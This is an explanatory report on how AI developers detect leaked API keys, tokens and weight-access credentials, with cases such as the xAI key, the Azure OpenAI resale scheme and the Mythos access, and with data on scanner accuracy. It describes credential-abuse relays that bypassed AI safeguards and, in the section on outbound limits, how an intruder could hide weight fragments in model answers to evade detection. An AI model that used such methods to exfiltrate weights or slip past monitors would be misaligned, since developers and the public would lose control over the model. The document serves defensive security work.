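# Detecting leaked API keys and model-access credentials at AI developers

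## The credentials of an AI developer and what it means to leak one

A credential is data, such as a password, that proves to a computer system that its holder may have access. A company that develops AI models also depends on keys and tokens that programs send to one another to query a model, fetch training data, change source code or copy the files that hold a model's trained parameters (its weights). These credentials can leak when developers paste them into public code or when malware copies them from laptops. Detection means finding a leaked credential and working out what it can do, so that someone can shut it off in time.

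### How a service recognises a caller

A person usually logs in with a password and a second factor, so a thief who has only the password can't log in. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's digital identity guidelines, classes a password as "something you know" and a device that generates one-time codes as "something you have". The device and the service share a secret key, and each computes the current code from that key and a clock or counter.

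After a login, the service gives the browser a session cookie, a piece of data that keeps the user logged in so that they don't have to repeat the login at every click. Under NIST's *Session Management*, the session continues for as long as the browser can present the secret that the service issued at login. A thief who copies the cookie can therefore get in without the password or the second factor. NIST points to an emerging remedy, device-bound session credentials, in which the browser proves cryptographically that it holds a secret without sending it.

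Programs can't read a code off a phone, so most of them use an API key, a string they send with each request to a service. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs.) An access token is similar, but the service issues it for stated permissions and often with an expiry time. NIST warns that an access token may stay valid long after the user has left the application. Keys and tokens often belong to a machine account, which is used by a program instead of a person, so there may be nobody to notice unusual activity.

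OpenAI's *API Overview* shows how a program asks OpenAI's server for the list of available models. One line of the request, the authorisation header, contains the word "Bearer" followed by the key. Two more lines may name the organisation and the project that the usage counts towards. The server returns the list if the key is valid, but nothing in the request proves who sent it.

The word "Bearer" has its financial sense, as in a bearer bond. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for this kind of header, defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use without proving possession of a cryptographic key. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* compares an API key to a credit card number because whoever obtains it can run up charges on the owner's account. Customers can reduce the risk with an optional list of permitted network addresses,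 described in OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety*. The server then rejects requests from any other address, even if they carry a valid key.

### Five groups of credentials

What a defender can do about a leaked credential depends on who issued it and who can revoke it. The issuer can tell whether the string is genuine and which account it belongs to. Revoking a credential makes it stop working at the service that issued it. An AI developer's credentials fall into five groups, which differ in who issues them and who can revoke them.

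AI developers issue API keys to customers, who put them into their own software. Anthropic's customers, for example, can delete a Claude key from their account page, and Anthropic can deactivate one without waiting for the customer. GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform, scans public repositories and notifies Anthropic when it finds a Claude key. Anthropic then automatically deactivates the key and emails the customer. GitGuardian, which sells software that looks for leaked credentials, can deactivate a Claude key only with an administrator's key from the same organisation as the leaked key, according to its documentation page *Claude API Key*.

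Employees hold keys to their own company's models, and these keys may give access to models that no customer can see. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that an employee of xAI, the company behind the Grok models, had exposed such a key in a GitHub repository. The account behind it could reach the public Grok models and what appeared to be unreleased and private ones. Revoking the key should have been easy, since xAI had issued it and could revoke it itself. GitGuardian alerted the employee on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team directly.

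An AI developer also uses keys to other companies' platforms for code hosting, recording training experiments, model hosting and cloud computing. The platform issues each key, usually at the request of a single employee. In SE Radio's *Dwayne McDaniel on the Engineering Challenges of Secrets Management*, McDaniel, who works for GitGuardian, points out that anyone with a GitHub account can create a personal access token. An AI developer may therefore depend on keys it has no record of.

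Unusually, some of these platforms let anyone who finds an exposed token have it revoked. GitHub (2026) accepts up to 1,000 tokens at a time, without a login, and permanently revokes the valid ones. Hugging Face, the main public host for AI models, does much the same, and its *Hub documentation* states that finders need no rights over the account that owns the token. An organisation's own managers may have less power to disable a token. When an organisation's owner revokes a member's fine-grained token (one limited to chosen permissions) on GitHub, the token can still read the organisation's public resources, and any SSH keys it created (keys for logging in to remote systems) still work.

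Employee logins and sessions form a fourth group. A typical example is an engineer's session cookie for the company's code host. The employee usually chooses the password, while the service issues the cookie, often after an identity provider, the system that lets one login open many services, checks the employee's login. The company's administrators can disable the login, but NIST notes that the identity provider and each service manage their sessions separately, so ending one session leaves the others running. A thief with a stolen cookie may therefore still have access to a service after an administrator disables the login.

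The fifth group, weight-access credentials, overlaps with the others because it is defined by what a credential gives access to. These credentials let their holder read or copy the files that contain a model's trained parameters. On Hugging Face, a few lines of code can pass a token to a standard library, which loads a private model. To transfer the files themselves, a program exchanges that token for a second one. According to Hugging Face's *Authentication and Authorization*, the second token only allows reading or writing a particular repository and branch, and the platform grants it only if the first token already carries that access. Hugging Face issues both tokens. Revoking the first should prevent further exchanges, but any second token already issued is a separate credential, and a responder has to find out when it expires. If a developer keeps weights in rented cloud storage, the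 cloud provider issues the credential and the developer's administrators revoke it.

### Exposure, compromise and misuse

People use the word "leak" for three situations that call for different evidence. Exposure means that people who should not have a credential can read it. Compromise means that an unauthorised party has obtained it. Misuse means that such a party has used it, whether to query a model, read or change data, spend money or copy files. A key in a public repository is exposed but not compromised if no stranger ever opens the repository, and a thief who obtains a working key has compromised it even if they never use it.

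A scanner can detect exposure from outside, and misuse leaves traces in the logs of the service that accepted the credential. Compromise is harder to detect, because copying a string from a web page usually leaves the owner no evidence. The xAI key is an exception because the person who obtained it said so publicly. GitGuardian reports that Philippe Caturegli, a security researcher at the firm Seralys, posted that he had obtained it from a public repository. His intentions were good, but he was not authorised to have the key, so it had gone from exposed to compromised. A scan of GitHub could not show whether anyone else had taken and used it.

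Owners often have to act before they know whether a key has been stolen or misused. In 2024, after Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to Spaces, its service for hosting applications, it recommended that users refresh any key or token, TechTarget reported. Suspicion of compromise is enough to justify this step, because waiting for proof of misuse leaves any thief with a working key.

Some cases are hard to classify under these definitions. If an engineer pushes a key to a public GitHub repository and deletes it a minute later, the key was still exposed, and a minute is long enough for someone to copy it. McDaniel says GitGuardian has scanned every new public commit (a saved change to code) since 2018, using a live feed that anyone can read. The owner usually can't rule out compromise, so the safe course is to revoke the key.

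Deleting the key may not have ended the exposure, because version-control software keeps earlier versions of every file, and the key stays in that history until somebody removes it. Developers find this hard. Basak, Neil and colleagues (2023) studied 779 questions posted on the Stack Exchange help sites from 2008 to 2021 in *What Challenges Do Developers Face About Checked-in Secrets in Software Artifacts?*, and found that removing a secret from version history was among the four most common problems. Of the questions about it, 45.7% had no answer that the asker accepted.

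A revoked key that is still publicly visible is no longer a credential, because it can no longer be used to authenticate, so its exposure does no further harm. But if the key was public for a month before it was revoked, somebody has to check that month's logs for misuse, including any new keys an intruder may have created.

Some strings look like credentials but are not secret. The organisation and project identifiers in the OpenAI request are sent with the key, but they only name an account and give no access to it, so publishing them is not a leak. A string that was safe to publish can later become a secret. *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, Leon's article for the scanning vendor Truffle Security, describes keys that Google had told developers to place in public web pages and that later gave access to its Gemini models.

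Finally, malware may copy a key from an engineer's laptop, and the thief may never publish it. By the definitions here, the key was exposed because the malware could read it, and it was compromised at the same time. A scan of public code will not find an unpublished key, so a clean result does not rule out this kind of theft. The owner might learn of it from an infostealer log (the package of passwords, cookies and files that malware has copied from one infected computer) or from odd activity on the account.

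### Four questions for detection

A string flagged by a scanner is only a candidate until someone checks whether it is a credential. Some services require two strings together, such as an identifier and a secret, and neither gives access alone. According to GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners*, GitHub raises an alert for paired credentials only when both halves appear in the same file. This reduces false alarms but misses pairs that a developer has split across two files.

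A candidate becomes a verified credential when the issuing service confirms that it still works. Under Jones and Hardt's standard, a server should refuse an expired, revoked or malformed token with the same error, "invalid_token", so a failed test may not show which of these applies. A key that still works can also fail the test. If the owner has restricted the key to certain network addresses, the service will refuse a tester elsewhere but would accept an intruder inside the owner's network.

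The format of a leaked key often points to its issuer, but the alert has to reach a person or team that can act on it. The xAI key stayed active for two months after a message about it went to one employee. Owners may also struggle to recognise their own keys. OpenAI, for example, displays a key in full only when the customer creates it. Records help, but not every organisation keeps them. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Token Sprawl in the Age of AI* (2026), which reports a survey commissioned by the vendor Oasis Security, more than 16% of organisations said that they do not track the creation of new AI-related identities, meaning machine accounts and their keys. The Alliance recommends assigning every token to an owning team and deciding in advance who can revoke it.

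The last question is the credential's reach, meaning everything it lets its holder read, change, spend or copy. The string itself may not reveal this. The xAI key, for example, was dangerous because of the account behind it. Services differ in how much they disclose. According to GitGuardian's *Hugging Face user access token*, Hugging Face lets a tool list a token's permissions, so a defender can quickly learn whether a leaked token can access private models. For Claude keys, GitGuardian checks whether a key is valid but doesn't analyze its permissions, and a defender who wants to know a key's reach has to ask Anthropic or the customer who owns it.

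## What a leaked credential lets its holder do, from querying a model to copying its weights

A leaked credential can let its holder query a model, read related data, change code or models, or copy the model's weights. One credential may allow several of these. Unauthorised queries run up a bill until the issuer revokes the key, but someone who has copied the weights can keep running the model without any credential.

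A leaked key that can query a private model does not give its holder the weights, because the developer's server runs the model and returns only the answers. The holder can still learn something about the model from those answers. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 attack that recovered a model's exact final layer with query access alone. The paper also mentions distillation, or training a second model on the first one's answers, and notes that the copies usually perform much worse than the original.

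### Stolen queries and their resale

A thief with a working key can query the model at the owner's expense or sell access to others. In SC Media's *12K hardcoded API keys and passwords found in public LLM training data*, Danny Brickman of Oasis Security calls this LLMjacking.

*Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) gives two examples of large bills from unauthorised use. In April 2026 a software architect found $25,000 of usage he had not authorised on the bill from his AI provider. Another organisation's bill reached nearly $1 million before it discovered and contained the fraud. Kirk works for Okta, which sells login and identity software. He names neither victim, so outsiders can't check the figures. The two cases are probably among the more striking ones Okta knows of, so they show how large a loss can get rather than its usual size.

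Sellers can offer access at 70% to 90% below the normal subscription price because someone else pays for the queries, though not always the owner of a stolen key. Kirk found that some sellers open many fake accounts and use up the free credits that cloud providers give to new customers. One such service had nearly 900 active users. A suspiciously cheap offer is therefore weak evidence that a credential has leaked.

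The best-documented case of resale comes from a lawsuit over Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for using OpenAI's models. Microsoft discovered the abuse in late July 2024 and sued ten people that December, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. The thieves had collected customers' API keys from public websites.

*Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI "Hacking as a Service" Scheme* (Schneier, 2025) summarizes the suit's account of how the service worked. A buyer sent a request to a relay server that the group ran. The relay attached a stolen key, made the request look like ordinary Azure traffic and forwarded it to Microsoft. With this arrangement, the buyer never needs to see the key. If the key's owner revokes it, an operator with other stolen keys can switch to one of them, and the buyer may not notice.

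Microsoft later named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, members of the group altered the AI services to bypass their safeguards, then sold access with instructions for making harmful images, including non-consensual sexual images of celebrities. A court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group depended on. These are one party's claims in a civil case, but Microsoft runs the servers that received the requests, so it was well placed to see how people used the keys.

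The customers whose keys the group used had to worry about the bill and also about the requests for those images, which arrived under their names. Kirk adds that investigators have a harder time tracing criminals who work through a stolen account.

He recommends a spending cap on every key. A cap of $1,000 would have saved the software architect about $24,000. But a thief can still do a lot of harm with $1,000 of queries, and once the cap is reached, the owner's programs stop working too.

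### Why a key to a restricted model matters more than its bill

Developers restrict access to some models because of what people could do with them. A thief needs only query access to use one of these models, and the damage can exceed the price of the queries. On 1 September 2026, for example, OpenAI classed its Astra model as having "Critical" cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

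A developer's internal credentials may be even more dangerous, because they can give access to versions of a model without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests in which Claude models deliberately ran without their cyber safeguards so that testers could measure what the models could do. Anyone who stole a credential for such a test could use the model without those safeguards. The xAI key raised the same concern, since it gave access to what appeared to be unreleased Grok models.

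In April 2026, outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at finding security flaws. Anthropic had released it to about 40 companies so that they could improve their defences before a wider release. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a few members of a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they got in with the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that they guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training services.

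Bloomberg based its account on one person familiar with the matter, but it also saw screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and said it had no sign that the activity went beyond the vendor. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks but still had access when the story appeared.

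Nobody had to publish the contractor's credentials, so a scan of public code would have found nothing. David Lindner, security chief at the vendor Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access to Mythos. Each person with access had a login they could lend or lose, and Anthropic could not supervise them as it supervises its own staff.

### Reading the data around a model

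Many credentials let their holder read records related to a model, such as logs of what users asked, training data, and staff lists, without giving access to the model itself. The evidence for this comes largely from the *Exposure Report* by Wiz, a cloud-security vendor that searched GitHub for credentials belonging to 50 AI companies.

Employees at one company, which did not allow Wiz to name it, had leaked several keys to Weights & Biases, a platform where developers record their training experiments. Wiz reports that these keys exposed the training data of many private models. Developers use such platforms mainly to chart the progress of training, but they often store data files there too, and a key that can read the charts may also be able to read those files.

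Wiz also found LangChain's own keys to LangSmith, the company's service for monitoring AI applications. Anyone holding the keys could list the organisation's members, which would help someone planning a further theft choose whom to impersonate and whom to send a phishing email. LangChain promptly fixed the leak.

Stolen data can help a thief reach a model even if it grants no access itself. The Mercor data revealed how Anthropic had done things in the past, which helped the forum members guess where to use the contractor's login to reach Mythos. A defender who judges a credential only by the market value of the data behind it will overlook this risk.

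An intruder can read much of an AI developer's internal data without reaching its model weights. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* describes how Cathedral, a security startup, broke into some of Anthropic's systems in 2026 through flaws in other companies' business software. Its AI agents read meeting transcripts, salary details, Slack messages and contact details of some customers and partners. Anthropic said that the agents did not reach source code or model weights, and that it shut off their access the same day. Cathedral did not use a leaked credential, but a stolen login to the same business systems would presumably not have reached the code or weights either. The claim about weights is Anthropic's own, and Anthropic also accused Cathedral of not disclosing everything it had done.

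Revoking a credential stops further reading but doesn't recover data that somebody has already copied. The developer then has to work out whose data was copied and whom to tell, which may take much longer than revoking the key.

### Changing code and models

A credential with write permission lets its holder alter models and code that other people rely on. A thief with a write token for a model repository could replace the model's files, and everyone who then downloaded the model would run the thief's version. A thief who could write to source code could add a few lines that collect other credentials whenever the program runs.

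Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the Mercor breach to LiteLLM, an open-source tool that attackers had tampered with. The data stolen from Mercor later helped outsiders find a restricted model at a different company.

After a token leaks, the owner's main work is checking what the thief saw and, if the token allowed writing, what the thief changed. The owner can't trust anything a write token could have changed until somebody has compared it with a clean copy. Version history makes this manageable for source code because it shows each change line by line. It is much harder for a model, because nobody can read through billions of numbers and spot the ones an intruder altered. If the thief changed training data, the effects may appear only after the developer has trained a model on it.

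Developers can require more than a write token to run code beside their most sensitive weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes that such code run only after it has been tested and cryptographically signed. A thief with a code-host token could still submit a change, but the machines holding the weights would not run it unless someone with the signing key had approved it. The standard is a preliminary draft by an industry task force. It acknowledges that the equivalent problem for training data is unsolved, because there is no reliable way to detect data poisoned by a skilled attacker.

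### Copying the weights

Wiz's most serious find was a Hugging Face token that gave access to about 1,000 private models at the same unnamed company. The token was in a deleted fork (a copy of a code repository), whose contents can remain readable after its owner deletes it. Because the token could read private models, it was a weight-access credential.

Wiz doesn't describe the thousand private models, which may include many small experiments and near-identical versions. It also doesn't say whether anyone else found the token. Even so, the forgotten token gave access to work the company had chosen to keep private, and its security team may not have known that the fork had ever existed.

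A thief could copy a large model within hours. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it would take about 4.4 hours at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, or about 27 minutes at ten gigabits per second. A model with 70 billion parameters, also stored at two bytes each, would take about 19 minutes at the slower speed.

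| Outbound speed | 2 TB, uncompressed | 125 GB, after 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | under 2 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 28 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 11.6 days |

These times assume the connection runs at full speed throughout. Real transfers are often slower, but a thief can run several at once.

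The last column follows from an experiment by Brown and colleagues. Developers normally compress a model only as far as it still runs efficiently, but a thief can compress it further and repair the damage later with extra training. The researchers reduced a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter, then trained it on about 0.01% as much text as its developers had used. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell by only 1.6%. They describe this as 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. They also suggest that larger models might be compressed 100-fold or more. They base this on how closely the compressed parameters match the originals, and did not test whether a trillion-parameter model still works after such compression.

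Someone with only a download token can't use this trick to save time, because the files arrive in the form the owner stored them. To compress them first, the thief has to run programs on a machine close to where the weights are stored. A credential for logging in to such a machine is therefore more dangerous than one that only allows downloads.

Either way, detection has to be fast. If a developer scans for leaked keys once a day, a thief who finds a weight-access token just after a scan could copy the 2 TB model five times at one gigabit per second before the next scan. The alert then has to reach someone who can revoke the token, and this step alone took two months in the xAI case. Detection can still work if the defender finds the token before any thief does. It may also help during a transfer, since Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. But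 revoking a token 27 minutes after the thief starts may be too late, and a developer that relies on people to react needs some way to slow the copying.

### Limits on outbound data and approval by two people

Model weights are so large that a cap on outbound data can make copying them take weeks without much disturbing ordinary use. For a service that answers in text, Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages a day, or 5,000 words, which is roughly 30 KB. A million users would then need about 30 GB a day. If the developer capped outbound data at that amount, a thief who used the entire allowance would need 67 days to extract 2 TB. Real services need a higher cap to handle busy hours, and those that send images, voice or video need a much higher one.

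A thief who wants to avoid notice can't take the entire allowance. Brown and colleagues describe an intruder who has already broken into the server and hides pieces of the weights inside answers to accounts under the intruder's control. They estimate the number of days needed as

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the model's size in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits that each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing the theft on any one day, the thief finishes undetected with probability (1 − p)^T.

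Suppose p is 1%. A theft that takes 100 days has a 37% chance of success. If the thief compresses the weights 16-fold, the theft takes just over six days and the chance rises to 94%. A cap that looks safe for the uncompressed weights may therefore be far too high. Brown and colleagues note that RAND's researchers had already pointed to uncertainty about the effective size of a model's weights.

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* set out much of the present thinking, grading security by the attacker that a developer should be able to resist. Thiergart and colleagues take the name SL5 from its highest level. They plan for an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a state's backing and a budget of up to $1 billion. They assume that some defences will fail against such an attack, so they call for a physical limit on the bandwidth leaving the site that holds the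 weights. Anyone with a legitimate reason to move more data would have to carry it out on encrypted storage. They admit that this limit might make it impossible to train one model across distant sites. SL5 is still mostly a plan, and the task force wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029.

Anthropic has described less drastic versions of the same measures. Its May 2025 report on the ASL-3 Standard, a set of protections for more capable models, lists limits on outbound bandwidth and systems that require two people to authorise an action. Anthropic designed these to protect weights from thieves who do not work for a state. In its announcement, quoted by AI for Less Suffering, Anthropic said that limiting outbound traffic makes weights harder to steal because they are so large. Anthropic has since revised its safety policy several times, with the latest listed revision in May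 2026, so the report is firm evidence only of what it had in place in 2025.

Not all outsiders accept that the measures are enough; one example is the LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*.

The post quotes the policy's description of its scope, which includes criminal groups, corporate spies and the company's employees but excludes sophisticated insiders and people working for a state. Any of these people could obtain a leaked credential.

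OpenAI's published measures emphasise isolation more. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists restricted network access, stronger protection and encryption of weights, and additional monitoring. It doesn't mention a bandwidth cap or two-person approval, although OpenAI may use both without having announced it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes keeping models in sandboxes, or sealed-off computing environments, during research. OpenAI wrote this with its own models' behaviour in mind, but a network boundary that stops a model from sending data out would also hinder a thief inside that boundary.

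These limits still work after a credential has leaked because they apply no matter who requests the files. A server will send the files to a thief who has a valid token, but only at the capped rate. If the cap stretches a 27-minute copy to 18 days, the developer has 18 days to notice the traffic and revoke the token. For this reason, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining outbound limits with rapid revocation. It also recommends a rule that no message may leave a model's server unless it answers a request from outside.

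A cap protects only large amounts of data. A staff list, a source code file, another API key or the answers to queries made with a stolen key will pass through it in moments. The cap also protects only the network on which the developer has installed it. When a company keeps private models on Hugging Face, a thief with its token downloads them from Hugging Face's servers, where the company's own cap doesn't apply. Configuration mistakes can also leave a gap. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, its test models reached the internet because a third party had set up the test environment wrongly.

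If copying weights requires a second employee's approval, a thief who has stolen one engineer's login can't get the files without deceiving the second person or stealing that person's login too. The check has to happen when somebody tries to copy the weights. If two people approve a token only when the platform issues it, a thief who steals it later can use it without further approval. Programs that load weights onto servers day and night can't wait for approval each time, so developers usually have to let them read the files unattended, and a thief who has one of those programs' keys can do the same.

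## Recognising a credential in text and testing whether it works

A leaked key in a large codebase is one short string among millions. Scanners look for strings that have the format of a known type of key, look random, or match a secret the company already holds. Some researchers use language models to sort the results. These methods yield only candidates, which the issuing service has to confirm.

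### Fixed patterns and checksums

A pattern describes the format of one type of credential: the characters it starts with (its prefix), its length, and the characters it can contain (its alphabet). Patterns work well when the format is unusual. For example, a Telegram bot token is a number followed by a colon and a run of letters and digits, and little else on the web looks like that.

GitHub's older tokens were harder to recognise because they were 40-character strings of digits and the letters a to f, with no prefix. Git, the version-control software that GitHub is built on, labels every commit with a string of the same length and alphabet, so a scanner can't tell the two apart by their form. In 2021 GitHub switched to a larger alphabet and gave each kind of token its own prefix, such as "ghp_" for personal access tokens, according to GitHub's *Authentication token format updates are generally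 available* (2021). GitHub expected the prefix alone to cut the rate of false positives (flagged strings that aren't secrets) to 0.5% for tokens in the new format.

GitHub's new tokens also end with a checksum, a short code calculated from the rest of the string. A scanner repeats the calculation and discards the string if the result doesn't match, without contacting GitHub. The checksum is 32 bits long, which allows about 4.3 billion values, so a random string with the right prefix almost never has a valid checksum. But the method is public, so anyone can make up a token that passes. A revoked token also passes, because revoking it doesn't change its characters.

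GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program* recommends that other companies build their keys the same way, with a unique prefix, a random string and a 32-bit checksum. But scanners may not always use the checksum. The Apache Software Foundation's *Draft ASF token standard FAQ* finds no evidence that GitHub verifies the checksums in other companies' tokens, and notes that GitHub does not mention a checksum for its own newer fine-grained tokens. In practice, scanners probably rely more on the prefix. Vercel's *New token formats and secret scanning* explains that the web-hosting company added prefixes to its keys when it began automatically revoking any that appear in public GitHub repositories.

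Different services sometimes use the same key prefix. *Secrets Story*, by the code-scanning vendor Semgrep, lists several shared prefixes. Keys from the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and older OpenAI keys both start with "sk-" and have similar formats. A scanner may therefore correctly recognise a string as a key but name the wrong issuer.

Loose patterns cause more errors than precise ones. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) examined samples of the errors that nine scanners made. Whispers flagged anything ending in "key" or "token", including placeholders such as "testkey", but missed real keys when the word came at the start. TruffleHog, a widely used open-source scanner, flagged part of a web address as a GitLab token because it had a suitable length and was near the word "gitlab". A precise pattern can also match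 a fake key, such as a dummy payment key made of the correct prefix and a row of ones.

Pattern matching finds only the types of key that someone has written a rule for. The scanner Whispers had rules dating from August 2021, so it had none for formats introduced later. Some scanners also skip certain file types. To avoid false alarms, GitGuardian's ggshield ignored web pages, although these were among the five file types with the most secrets in the test data.

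Rewriting a key in another form also hides it from scanners. In February 2025, GitHub began to detect tokens in Base64, a common way of converting data into plain characters, but only for four of its own token types (GitHub, 2025). *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study of keys exposed on public websites, found 15% of the keys in Base64 and another 18% written as numeric character codes. A scanner that read only plain text would have missed this third of the keys. Most of these site owners probably weren't trying to hide anything, but one told the researchers that they had scrambled their keys so that scanners wouldn't flag them.

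### Randomness

Some credentials have no fixed format, so scanners also look for strings that seem random. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, in bits per character:

H = −Σ p log2 p

Here p is the share of the string made up of one particular character, and the sum runs over all the different characters in the string. In "password", the letter s makes up a quarter of the string and adds 0.5 bits. The other six letters each make up an eighth and add 0.375 bits, for a total of 2.75 bits. In a string of 20 different characters, each makes up a twentieth, and the entropy is log2 20, or 4.32 bits.

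A scanner that flags everything above 3.5 bits would therefore skip "password" and flag the 20-character string. It would also flag most commit labels. These are hashes, strings of fixed length that a program calculates from data such as the contents of a file. With an alphabet of 16 characters, a hash can't exceed 4 bits, but one that Basak and colleagues quote scores about 3.8. The calculation makes a hash look random, but a hash doesn't give anyone access to anything. Websites publish the hashes of files so that users can check their downloads.

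The formula also ignores the order of the characters and what they mean. The phrase "ThisIsAReallyLongString" scores 4.09 bits, and a random-looking string that Basak and colleagues compare it with scores 4.11, so no threshold can usefully separate the two. (The paper gives the scores the other way round, but this doesn't change the conclusion.)

An entropy threshold of 3.5 misses short secrets. A string of n characters can't score more than log2 n bits, so a password of 11 characters or fewer stays below the threshold however random it is. Lowering the threshold would catch more passwords but also a great deal of ordinary text. Entropy is more useful as a second test for strings that already match a pattern. For instance, it would reject the payment key made of ones.

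### Matching against known secrets

A company that keeps its credentials in one place can search its code for those exact strings. *Sniffing for Codebase Secret Leaks with Known Production Secrets in Industry* (Ding, Khakshoor and colleagues, 2020) describes two such tools. Both get the strings from the company's secret managers, the systems that store credentials and control who can use them. The researchers expected very few false alarms because a match means that a real secret has appeared in the code.

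One tool fetches every secret and searches the whole codebase for each one, allowing for spaces and up to five other characters between consecutive characters of the secret. It can therefore find a key that a programmer has split across two lines.

The other tool checks each change when a developer uploads it for review. It stores hashes of the secrets, because fetching all the secrets every time was too slow and keeping a copy of them on the scanning machine would have given thieves another place to steal them. The tool splits the new code into pieces, hashes each piece and looks for the result in its list. The same secret always gives the same hash, so a leaked key shows up as a match, but a thief who steals the list can't work backwards from a hash to a long random key. Short passwords are less safe, because the thief can hash millions of likely ones and compare the results.

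Hashing finds only exact matches. A single extra character changes the hash, so this tool would miss the split key that the slower search finds. Both tools also miss every secret outside the secret manager. For an AI developer, these may include tokens that employees created for themselves on platforms such as GitHub or Hugging Face. Some stored secrets are whole files containing a username and a password, and Ding and colleagues had not yet found a way to separate the secret part. They planned to compare their tools with ordinary scanners but had no results to report, so their expectation of few false alarms is based on the tools' design.

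### How often scanners are right

Precision and recall measure how well a scanner performs. Precision is the share of its alerts that are genuine secrets, and recall is the share of all genuine secrets that it finds. Both matter because a scanner can achieve perfect recall with almost no precision by flagging every string, or perfect precision by flagging a single obvious key and missing every other secret.

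Basak and colleagues ran their nine scanners on SecretBench, a public collection of 818 GitHub repositories. Researchers had labelled 97,479 candidate secrets in it by hand and judged 15,084 to be genuine. Five of the scanners had a precision below 7%. The table shows results for five of the nine. In its recall column, a secret counts as found if the scanner reported it at least once in the right repository.

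| Scanner (2023) | Alerts | Genuine alerts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's own scanner | 1,721 | 1,292 | 75% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 21,047 | 46% | 88% |
| ggshield | 167,046 | 32,277 | 19% | 46% |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 5,426 | 6% | 52% |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | 4,777 | 0.3% | 67% |

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the scanners have changed. The comparison also wasn't entirely fair, since SecretBench used Gitleaks and TruffleHog to collect its candidates, which favours those two. But the table does show a real trade-off between false alarms and missed secrets. GitHub's scanner looked for specific formats, so it raised few false alarms but missed nearly two thirds of the secrets. SpectralOps found about two thirds, but someone would have had to read 1.5 million alerts to identify them.

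A scanner's overall recall can also differ greatly from its recall for a particular type of secret. TruffleHog found 98% of the database and server addresses that contained credentials, compared with 52% of all secrets. Basak and colleagues therefore advise developers to choose a scanner for the kinds of secret they use.

### Classifiers and language models

A person can often tell a real key from a dummy by reading the code around it. Classifiers are programs trained on labelled examples to do the same. SpectralOps used machine learning in 2023 and still had the lowest precision in the table, but newer studies using language models report much better results.

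Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025), in *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, used patterns to find candidates in data from SecretBench, then gave each one to a language model with a 200-character window of the surrounding code. Their best model was the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which is small enough to run on one graphics card. They trained it further on 24,000 labelled candidates, half of them genuine, and tested it on 1,500 secrets and 1,500 other strings. It missed 37 secrets and wrongly flagged 4 of the other strings, giving a recall of 97.5% and a precision of 99.7%.

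Most of the improvement came from the extra training. Without it, and with no examples in the prompt, the same model did little better than chance. GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024, reached 93% precision and 95% recall with a few examples in the prompt and no extra training. A company that runs a small model on its own machine doesn't have to send its code, and any keys in it, to an outside service.

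Some of the 37 misses came from differing definitions of a secret. For example, SecretBench labels certain public keys as sensitive, but the researchers had told the model to treat them as harmless. The model missed others because they were private keys too long for it to read in full.

*Argus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) checks the string itself, then the text near it, and finally where the rest of the project uses it. A private key in a file of its own may look like a test key until the system finds that the payment code loads it. On 97 cases, Argus had a precision of 96.4% and a recall of 94.6%. Without the final stage, its precision was only 83%. The sample was small, however, and the reported accuracy amounts to five mistakes. The researchers also drew the cases from TruffleHog's results, so the test excludes any secrets that TruffleHog missed.

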